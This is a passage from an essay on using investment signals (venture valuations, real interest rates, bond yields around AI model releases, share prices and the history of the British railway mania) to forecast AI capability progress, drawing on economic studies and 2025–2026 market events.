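Headline valuations also tend to overstate what investors think a company is worth, because the newest investors often get shares with better terms than everyone else's. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a tenth of a lab, which gives a headline valuation of $10 billion. The investor's preferred shares entitle it to get its $1 billion back before other shareholders receive anything. The lab has an even chance of selling for $10 billion or $1 billion. The investor gets $1 billion in either case, as a tenth of the higher price or all of the lower one. It therefore breaks even, although the lab is worth $5.5 billion on average, little more than half the headline figure.

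*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2019) estimated the size of this effect for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with a reported valuation above $1 billion. Thirty percent had put their newest investors ahead of all others, 24 percent had let them veto a stock-market listing at a low price, and 15 percent had guaranteed them a return if the company went public. Once Gornall and Strebulaev priced each class of shares separately, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion. The headline price overvalued common shares, which have none of these protections, by 56 percent. In an earlier sample of 116 unicorns, the headline figure was more than double the estimated value for 13, according to Stanford GSB (2017), Strebulaev's business school.

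The stake sold can also be small. SSI raised about $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, so the buyers of roughly 6 percent of the company set a price for all of it. Those buyers were probably the most optimistic of the investors SSI approached. Anyone who thought the company was worth $10 billion didn't take part, so the figures don't reflect their estimates.

### Funding booms and failure rates

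A higher failure rate among startups funded during an investment boom could mean that investors backed worse companies or riskier ones. The survivors' performance helps distinguish the two, because risky companies that succeed tend to succeed on a larger scale, while bad ones do poorly even if they survive.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used this difference to test what happens in booms. They followed 12,285 American startups that raised their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010. They split the twenty years into three periods and called a quarter "active" if investors funded more new startups in it than in the median quarter of its period. The last three rows of the table cover only startups that went public.

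| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| New startups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed outright | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the share of startups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per startup funded in active quarters and $26 million per startup funded in quieter ones. So the startups from active quarters weren't worse on average, even though more of them failed, at least before subtracting the larger sums they had raised.

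These averages could mislead, since a startup that raises money in a boom may also go public in one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that went public in the same year, and controlled for the level of the stock market, the industry and the company's revenue. A fairly busy funding quarter (the 75th percentile) was still associated with a $54 million higher value on going public than a fairly quiet one (the 25th), and with a failure rate of 35 percent rather than 20. Excluding startups first financed in the dot-com years of 1998–2000 shrinks the estimated link between funding activity and failure by more than half, though it remains statistically significant.

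Investors might take more risk in booms because the technology on offer is riskier and more promising. If so, a boom in AI funding would be a sign that the technology is promising. To separate this from the effect of money itself, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, often in old industries, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to treat buyout and venture funds as one kind of asset and give money to both together. When venture funding rose for this reason, investors still moved towards riskier startups, and the estimated effect was even larger. The method fails if buyout fundraising predicts how risky inventions will be two years later, which seems unlikely but is hard to rule out.

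The same investors changed their behavior over the cycle, the most experienced ones most successfully. Less experienced investors also had more failures in busy quarters, but without clearly larger successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", along with more radical projects. In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest a reason. Experimental companies need several rounds of funding to prove themselves, so investors avoid them when they fear that later rounds won't come, and a boom removes that fear. In *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review of later research, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf again emphasize that booms can change which companies get money, and on what terms, even if the opportunities stay the same. Since two of the three reviewers wrote the original study, this is weaker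 confirmation than an independent replication.

A forecaster who sees a boom in AI startups should therefore expect a wider spread of results, with more labs that achieve nothing and a few that do better than the usual winners. The boom gives little reason to raise the forecast for the typical lab. It is uncertain how well this applies to the largest AI labs, because the startups in the sample raised an average of $5.5 million in their first round, while SSI raised $1 billion in its first.

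Within this research, the patent results come closest to testing whether funding predicts technical progress, but they concern patenting by individual companies that went public. None of these studies tests whether venture funding for AI predicts later gains in AI capability. Such a test would have to check whether funding for, say, robotics or coding agents improves a forecast of their later benchmark scores that already uses their earlier scores. Otherwise, it might only detect that investors fund whatever has just started to work.

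### What investors get to see

Before they pay, investors can ask a lab for information that outsiders rarely see, such as demonstrations of unreleased models, monthly revenue, research plans and the names of people about to join or leave. Demonstrations matter most for a near-term forecast, because a model that already works inside a lab may be on sale within a year. Revenue shows how well the current product sells, and news of hiring tends to leak anyway.

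SSI's first investors can't have seen much, because the company was three months old, so they were paying for Sutskever's record. Nvidia saw more before it announced a "substantial" investment in SSI in July 2026. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (智东西, 2026) reports that it had deep access to the lab's highly confidential research. Press reports put the undisclosed amount at $5 billion. SSI says the deal will let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

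Nvidia had a commercial reason to invest billions in SSI, which makes the deal weaker evidence of a technical advance than an informed buyer's spending would otherwise be. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, so the deal won Nvidia a customer from a competitor. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that SSI will repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, treats Nvidia's praise for SSI's research as a business partner's endorsement of the research direction, because Nvidia wasn't assessing a finished model.

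Likelihood ratios show the difference between the two kinds of investor. Suppose a fund with nothing to sell would back 40 percent of labs that had a real advance to show and 10 percent of labs that didn't. Its investment has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a forecaster who gave a lab a 10 percent chance of having a real advance would raise that to 31 percent. A chip supplier that gains a customer in either case might back 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. Its ratio is 1.6, and the estimate would rise only to 15 percent, even if both investors saw the same demonstration. These percentages are invented, but the supplier's second motive lowers the ratio whatever they are.

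SSI's investors have made at least one prediction that outsiders could check. In late August, Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides, said SSI would launch its first language model by early the following week. Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning as it read, which current models can't do. FutureSearch (2026) reports that by mid-November SSI had released no model, product or research paper in 29 months. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gives an 8 percent chance that SSI will show anything before the end of the year, but still forecasts a valuation of about $32 billion.

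SSI may have a working model and be keeping it private, which would fit its strategy of avoiding product cycles. Still, an investor with better access than almost anyone got the near-term date wrong. Globes also reports that some backers are pressing Sutskever to show progress, which would be odd if they had all seen a breakthrough.

SSI's founders know more about its odds of success than any investor, but their choices give mixed evidence. SSI reportedly turned down an acquisition offer from Meta, which Sutskever would have had less reason to do if the research were going badly. Another founder, Daniel Gross, left in 2025.

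Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has given outsiders more to judge. Nvidia agreed to invest in March 2026, four months before the lab released its first model, Inkling. It is a large model with 975 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), all of which can be downloaded (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The lab admits that Inkling isn't the best model available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026) and offers it mainly for companies to adapt to their own needs.

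In September the lab was nonetheless in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relays a later figure of $5–6 billion for the round, about half of it from Nvidia. The venture firm Accel was in talks to lead it. Accel already owned shares, so it knew the company well, but a higher price would also increase the paper value of its stake. In November the round was still in preparation and a third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко's Russian news report, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

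So investors value SSI, which has released nothing, about as highly as Thinking Machines, whose first model anyone can test and find behind the leaders. If they expect Thinking Machines to earn its money by customizing models for businesses, they can value it at $40 billion without believing it will ever build the most capable AI. SSI plans to sell nothing before it has built a superintelligence, so its investors are betting on capability, but we don't know what odds they assign to success.

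### Where the money goes

Total funding, the headline figure, is a poor one for forecasting. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. A few giant rounds can move a sum like that by tens of billions, and even a single company's total can be uncertain. FutureSearch puts SSI's total at about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while 智东西 reports that the data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment.

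Shifts in funding between subfields can be more revealing, because a general boom raises all of them. If AI funding triples and funding for one approach grows ninefold, something other than the boom has probably changed investors' minds about that approach. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that plentiful money itself pushes investors towards novel projects, so the share going to unproven ideas should rise in a boom even if none of them has become more promising. A fairer comparison is between approaches that are about equally speculative, such as two new training methods.

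Investors have recently put billions into new labs with unconventional research plans. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, wants to train AI with far less data and compute than today's leading models need. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter, and a newcomer with $1 billion can't compete by doing the same thing on a smaller scale. New labs therefore have to pitch something different whether or not the standard approach of training ever larger models is reaching its limits, so the funding may not mean that investors doubt that approach.

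The round is still better evidence than its size suggests, since the venture firms that led it, Index and Lux, don't sell chips. They presumably think there is a worthwhile chance that AI can learn from much less data. If it can, a given amount of computing power would produce more capability, and forecasts based on data-center spending would be too low.

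## What share prices and bond yields say about AI

Public markets reflect a wider range of opinion than venture rounds do, because pessimists can take part. An investor who thinks Nvidia is overvalued can sell its shares, or borrow shares and sell those, but can only stay away from a private lab that seems overvalued. Share and bond prices also change every trading day, while a lab may go a year between funding rounds.

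### Why a market price might be the best forecast

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to make unusual profits by trading on it. If published facts showed that a share selling for $100 was worth $120, traders would buy it until its price reached $120. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who applied the hypothesis to AI in a January 2023 essay, stress that a price is "almost certainly wrong". It is only the best available guess, in that nobody can know from public information whether it is too high or too low.

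Share prices can reveal secret information, as the economist Armen Alchian showed at RAND in the 1950s. After hydrogen bomb tests were publicly announced in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent, while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. Alchian correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium, which was secret, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper.

AI may be a harder case, since prices can only reflect possibilities that traders think about. One reader of the essay objected that traders have no estimate of the probability of transformative AI (AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution). Another pointed out that Jane Street, a large trading firm, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. Defenders of the essay replied that traders have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities that others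 ignore. That incentive is surely stronger for next quarter's chip sales than for the economy of 2040, because a fund that makes the right bet ten years too early may lose its clients before the bet pays off.

The readers also argued about Covid. Some of them had started preparing for a pandemic weeks before American shares began to crash on February 20, 2020. But February 21 was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence of international spread rather than overlooking the risk.

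Disputes over whether a market price is wrong are hard to settle because they require a theory of what the right price would be, and any mismatch could mean the theory is wrong. The economist Eugene Fama made this point in 1970, and it applies equally to attempts to detect expectations about AI in interest rates.

### The interest-rate argument

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so anyone can look up the real rate for periods of up to thirty years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this rate should be high if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remain.

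In its simplest form, the argument is one line:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer having something now to having it next year), δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. The curvature γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

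Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 percent and curvature at 1. If investors expect growth of 2 percent a year and no extinction, the real rate should be 1 + 0 + 1 × 2, or 3 percent. If they expect growth of 10 percent, the rate should be 11 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent would add another percentage point. In the market data Chow and colleagues used, real rates never went above 5 percent.

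The size of the jump depends on the curvature, which economists dispute. Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with real rates across countries and estimated the curvature at about 0.53 on average. At that value, faster growth would raise the rate by about four points instead of eight, which would still be easy to notice.

Uncertainty matters more. Suppose investors think growth will either jump to 10 percent immediately and stay there for thirty years, or remain at 2 percent. The table applies the same theory, with a curvature of 1, to a thirty-year bond.

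| Chance of 10 percent growth | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A 50% chance of a boom raises the interest rate by only two percentage points, a quarter of the rise if the boom were certain. After thirty years, people would be about 1.8 times as rich as now if growth is slow and about 20 times as rich if it is fast. An extra dollar would be worth eleven times as much to them in the slow case. Savers therefore buy bonds mainly to prepare for slow growth, which keeps the rate low.

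In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on March 31, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years and 1.15 points higher than at the end of 2022. The table's assumptions would imply a little under a one-in-three chance of a boom if AI explained that whole increase, but the chance could be close to zero if AI explained none of it. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably caused the rise in rates since the pandemic. In the cross-country data, changes in expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the changes in real rates.

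The interest rate is good evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of an AI-driven boom, but it is too imprecise to separate a 2 percent chance from a 15 percent one. It is also evidence about consumption rather than capability. AI could learn to complete month-long software projects by 2027 while the economy grew at 3 percent, and the formula would add only one percentage point to the rate. Halperin says that even 5 percent growth, which would be astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

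Halperin adds that borrowing by technology companies, such as Meta's $27 billion of bonds, is probably already pushing rates up. A forecaster who treats high capex and rising rates as separate signs of optimism would partly be counting the same data center spending twice.

The formula can also fail outright. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge two cases in which the formula fails. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay as valuable as before, and people will keep saving. The same is true if people mostly care about being richer than their neighbors, since a boom that enriches everyone equally leaves them no more satisfied.

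### A bet that pays when money no longer matters

Suppose an investor is sure that transformative AI will arrive in three years and that most others haven't noticed. Critics of the interest-rate argument doubt that this investor has any reason to trade. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 million on the day after AI either kills everyone or makes everyone fabulously rich. The money will be worthless to the ticket's holder, so nobody will buy the ticket the day before. A buyer two days before can't expect to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the ticket is worth nothing today even if everyone knows that it will pay.

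Such an investor would do better to spend more now. But one person's spending, even a billionaire's, can't noticeably reduce the world's savings. Interest rates would rise only when tens of millions of people saved less, so rates could stay low even while the best-informed investors were certain that AI was close.

Chow and colleagues have two answers. The first is that the investor doesn't have to hold the bet until the end. If other investors come to agree while life is still normal, interest rates will rise and bond prices will fall. A rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a typical fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by roughly 60 percent, and anyone who had bet against the fund could enjoy the profit. Anyone who rules this out has to believe both that AI will transform the world almost overnight and that investors will be slow to expect it.

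Their second answer is to borrow, which works even if nobody else ever changes their mind. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction within a year, and can borrow $10 without interest, expects to repay only $5.

The first answer is weakest for the shortest forecasts, because an investor who expects AI in three years needs the rest of the market to agree within perhaps two. The second is sound advice for an individual, but lenders limit how much one person can borrow, so many believers would have to follow it before world interest rates moved. I think the critics are right that low rates reflect the average saver more than the best-informed trader.

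However, their argument assumes that money will stop mattering after AI arrives, and many investors evidently expect it to still matter. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled households whose control over AI labor depends on their wealth when AI arrives. In that model, expecting AI raises interest rates substantially before it arrives.

### Bond yields around model releases

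Many things affect the level of interest rates, but a sudden change when a developer releases a model is easier to link to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studies US government bond yields around each of 30 release dates. The releases were by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and ran from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until the government repays it, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises.

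On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began about 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models, and lasted at least six weeks afterwards.

Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases, which counts as good news about the pace of progress, and further away around the time of the other 13. The table shows how often random dates would produce a change in yields at least as extreme as the real one, corrected for testing many kinds of bond at once.

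| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 with bad news | 98% | 74% |

The decline is concentrated around the good news. It is still a decline when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one, two or three releases, although leaving out some combinations makes it statistically insignificant. A stricter test, which allows for developers timing their releases in response to one another, gives 3 percent for good news in the shorter window and 12 percent in the longer one. The result is only suggestive because the sample is small and many of the windows overlap, especially in 2025.

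If this result holds up, it shows that traders sometimes consider AI. But yields fell, and the interest-rate argument implies that good news about AI should have raised them.

### Why yields might fall on good news

Taken literally, the standard theory implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, each release could have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance that makes money pointless, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. For the growth explanation to hold, investors would have to believe that three years of AI progress had eliminated most of a normal growth rate. Andrews and Farboodi find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

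One reason interest rates might not rise during an AI boom is that investors expect the gains to be unequal. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent and the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, rather than rising to the 12 percent given by the simple formula. The rate falls because owners of risky assets get the gains, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. A related theory is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they get.

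Good news about AI could also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that growth affects taxes far more than spending. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they calculate that if productivity grew 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Faster growth would do the opposite, making investors more confident of repayment and willing to accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern.

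Yields could thus fall by the same amount whether investors expect AI to slow growth or multiply it. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

Most of the models in the original study were closed, meaning that only the developer has the parameters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines 24 closed models and 23 open ones, which anyone can download and run. Yields on thirty-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Over all 47 releases the effect was close to zero, so there would be no large cumulative change in beliefs to explain.

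The two kinds of model use similar technology, so it's hard to read the contrast as investors' judgment of what AI can do. Investors may instead be reacting to who will profit from it, or open models may encourage a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, which would push rates up. The rise around open releases is the less certain of the two findings, because in some of Björkegren's tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend.

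Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts closer and those that moved them further away, the split that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open models. Until someone reconciles the two studies, forecasters shouldn't change a capability forecast in either direction because yields fell after a release.

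### Why share prices are harder to read

Chow and colleagues consider share prices a worse guide than bond yields to investors' opinions about AI, though shares seem the more natural place to look. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, a government may seize the profits, or the winning company may be private, so the public can't buy its shares.

Faster growth can lower share prices, because it raises interest rates as well as profits. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate. With impatience of 1 percent and a curvature of 1, r − g is 1 percent at any growth rate, so faster growth doesn't change the multiple. With a curvature of 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent increases r from 5 to 21 percent, and the share's price falls from 33 times its yearly dividend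 to 9 times. This applies to the average company, but an AI company whose profits grow much faster than the economy could still gain value.

Fear of AI can also raise AI share prices. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, because the shares will do well if that happens. In the model, a 1 percent chance of such an upheaval each year makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive relative to their dividends as other shares. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen warns that one result, on a separate question, is incorrect as written. The insurance motive is plausible, and it means that a rise in AI shares needn't reflect higher hopes for AI companies.

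Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 index of large American companies when AI models were released, whether the news was good or bad. Releases should move Nvidia's price if it follows AI capability, but an efficient price responds only to surprises, and traders may follow AI more closely than Metaculus forecasters do. The result therefore doesn't prove that share prices ignore capability, but it gives forecasters little reason to use them to measure it.

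### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open model that was cheap for its abilities. A week later Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. Björkegren cites a news report from the time that linked the fall to doubts about AI spending. If a good model needed so little computing power, perhaps companies had ordered too many chips.

Whether that follows depends on how much more customers buy when costs fall. Suppose a new method halves the number of chips needed for a task. If customers then buy one and a half times as many tasks, chip use falls by 25 percent. If they buy three times as many, it rises by 50 percent. The difference matters a great deal to Nvidia's shareholders, but in both cases each chip does twice as much work.

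A forecaster of capability should therefore have treated R1 as mildly good news, despite the sharp fall in the share price that day. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms lengthen the time horizon, as more training compute does. The fall was a reason to expect fewer chip orders, but the expected drop didn't happen, and the five hyperscalers' capex rose by 69 percent in 2025. The investors who sold may still have been responding to a real risk that didn't materialize.

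The delay is hard to reconcile with the efficient-market hypothesis. Anyone could download R1 a week before the crash, and DeepSeek's earlier V3 model had already shown how little a good model might cost to train. Traders may have needed the week to work out what a finished model meant for Nvidia. If so, forecasters shouldn't assume that prices already reflect all public information about models two or three years away.

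### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5 percent. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell by 9 percent and its competitor AMD by 17 percent. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, also dropped sharply. That left the index almost 12 percent below its October 6 record. It was slightly lower still on December 4, the day of Xinhua's report *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

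The Straits Times attributes the fall to worries about funding and to the Democrats' election victory, which made investors fear tougher scrutiny of AI and delays to data centers. But the election was on November 3, and American shares had their best day in three months on November 4, according to the Associated Press's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors may have needed a day to absorb the result, or journalists may have picked the most obvious news to explain a fall that had several causes.

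None of the reported causes was disappointment with AI's capabilities, which were advancing quickly. Two weeks later, METR reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. A forecaster who used the Nasdaq to measure AI progress would have lowered their forecast when the direct evidence was a reason to raise it.

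The sell-off did contain information about later years. If voters and regulators delay data centers, developers will have less compute than they planned, mostly from 2028 onwards, because much of the equipment for 2027 is already on order. Falling share prices can also slow investment by making finance more expensive. If investors required a return of 20 percent on AI equipment instead of 15, with depreciation of 25 percent, the user cost would rise from 40 to 45 cents per dollar of equipment. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms would then want about 16 percent less capital. This would affect companies like CoreWeave, which depend on outside finance, sooner than the hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses, which could ignore it for a while.

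A forecaster in November 2026 should therefore have kept the 2027 capability forecast unchanged and slightly lowered the 2029 forecast, mainly because of the political news. The size of the fall in share prices was a poor guide to how much to lower it, because shares are claims on profits over decades, and a small change in expected taxes, regulation or interest rates can move their prices by several percent in a day.

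### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Until Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, stock-market investors who wanted to bet on a leading American AI developer mostly had to buy a company like Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other businesses. Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). Forlini reports that by December 4 they were about 45 percent above the offer price.

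Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share and about $2.2 trillion at the December price, a rise of almost half in roughly a week. METR had published its finding of faster progress on November 20, the day after the listing, but the shares still fell below the offer price. It's hard to name a change in Claude's abilities that would explain both the fall in late November and the rise in early December.

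A newly listed company's share price is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of its shares, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price for the rest, much as in a venture round. Traders also had no history of quarterly results to judge the company by, and the wider market was falling. The price should become more informative as more shares come onto the market and Anthropic publishes regular accounts.

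Even then it will mostly reflect how much of AI's benefit Anthropic can keep. A developer's revenue can stall while AI improves, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

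## What past technology bubbles got right and wrong

A bubble is a period in which asset prices are far higher than the assets' later earnings justify. Calling the AI boom a bubble is therefore a claim about investors' returns, although people often use it to mean that AI is overrated. The technology behind a bubble may fail, or it may change the whole economy even though investors lose their money.

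### Prices and payments

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* writes the price of an asset as the sum of two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, the sum of all the payments the owner will receive, with later payments counting for less. B is the bubble, the rest of the price. Suppose a share costs $100 and investors require a return of 10 percent a year. If the company pays $10 a year forever, F is $100 and there is no bubble. If it pays only $5, F is $50 and half the price is a bubble. The quality of the company's product affects this calculation only through the payments.

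Those payments can be small even when the product is excellent, because innovators usually keep little of the benefit. Harford points out in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025) that AI could therefore be very good for society and a disaster for its investors.

Investors may knowingly pay more than an asset's underlying value if they expect to sell it to someone else at a higher price. Suppose the bubble has a 20 percent chance of bursting each year, which would wipe out this excess. To earn 10 percent a year on the excess on average, investors need it to grow by 37.5 percent in every year the bubble survives (1.10/0.80). Prices can therefore climb steeply before a crash even if nobody is fooled.

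Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, distinguishes the popular meaning of "bubble", a long rise in prices followed by a collapse, from the economic one, a price that differs from fundamental value. A crash doesn't prove that there was a bubble in the economic sense, because a price that matched fundamental value can also halve when interest rates rise or a government introduces a new tax.

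### The railway mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, and by 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of track. Good harvests and low interest rates then set off a rush to build more. Every new line needed permission from Parliament, which approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The table uses figures from Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

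| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £11.4 million | £1,890 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £15.0 million | £2,045 |
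| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen by 64 percent by October 1849. Yet investment kept rising until 1847, and by the end of 1849 the network was about two and a half times as long as it had been at the end of 1845. Lines took years to build, and investors had bought their shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in installments. By the time they lost hope, they had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return made more sense than abandoning it. A forecaster who concluded from the falling share prices of late 1845 that railway building was about to stop would have been wrong for years.

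Railway promoters forecast demand by hiring "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving along a route by road and canal, then usually doubled the number of passengers to estimate rail traffic. This method predicted revenue well in the 1830s. For the lines of the 1840s, revenue was 30 to 40 percent below forecast, construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40 percent.

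None of these errors was enormous, but together they ruined the investment. For every £100 of planned cost, promoters typically expected about £11.40 of revenue a year and a profit of about £7, a return of about 7 percent. Actual revenue was 35 percent lower, at £7.40, which left a profit of £3.70. Because the line had also cost £150 to build, the return was only 2.5 percent.

Most investors hoped for returns of about 10 percent and thought the traffic takers were being cautious. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million of revenue by 1850 or 1852, ten times the 1845 figure. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Hardly anyone at the time worked out such a total, so Odlyzko inferred the £60 million from the size of network and the profits that people discussed. It assumes a much bigger network than companies built, but even the lines that opened earned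 far less than investors had hoped.

In 1846, passenger numbers on 13 established railway lines were 130 percent above the original estimates, a figure that railway supporters publicized widely and that encouraged investors. But the average trip was only 15 miles, while forecasters had assumed that most people would travel the full length of a line, so revenue on the early lines had only matched the forecasts. Counts of AI users, or of the tokens they consume, could mislead investors in the same way if most of the growth comes from cheap or free use.

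The mania also had many critics, including *The Times*. They mostly asked where the country would find the money, labor and iron, and rarely whether enough people would use the lines. Debates about whether AI companies can get enough electricity and finance also leave out whether enough people will use what the companies build.

The railway enthusiasts were right about the technology. Britain's network reached about 24,000 miles, roughly the size they had imagined, but in the early 1920s instead of around 1850. In 1905 railway revenue was £109 million, or 6 percent of GDP.

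### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko thinks the figures published in newspapers by the summer of 1846 were enough to show that the British railway industry's capital would exceed £200 million by 1850, and that revenue could not grow fast enough to pay 10 percent on it. The calculation needed only ordinary arithmetic, and he calls the failure to do it a "collective hallucination".

Campbell defends the investors by asking whether they valued railways differently from other companies. For each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850, Campbell compared the dividend yields (yearly dividend divided by share price) of established railways with those of large banks, insurers, canals and similar businesses, allowing for size and risk. A low yield means buyers are paying a lot for each pound of dividends, which is reasonable if dividends are about to grow. The table shows how the result changes when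 the comparison allows for later dividend growth.

| Later dividend growth taken into account | Weeks in which railways looked overpriced |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Next two years | 0 |
| Next six years | 41 |

Investors judged railways' prospects sensibly for the next two years but badly for the years after that, and Campbell calls them myopic but rational. Among individual companies, those with relatively high share prices raised their dividends faster than others for two years, but in the fourth and fifth years the relationship reversed. Average railway dividends rose until 1847, reaching 7.3 percent of the shares' face value, then fell to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850.

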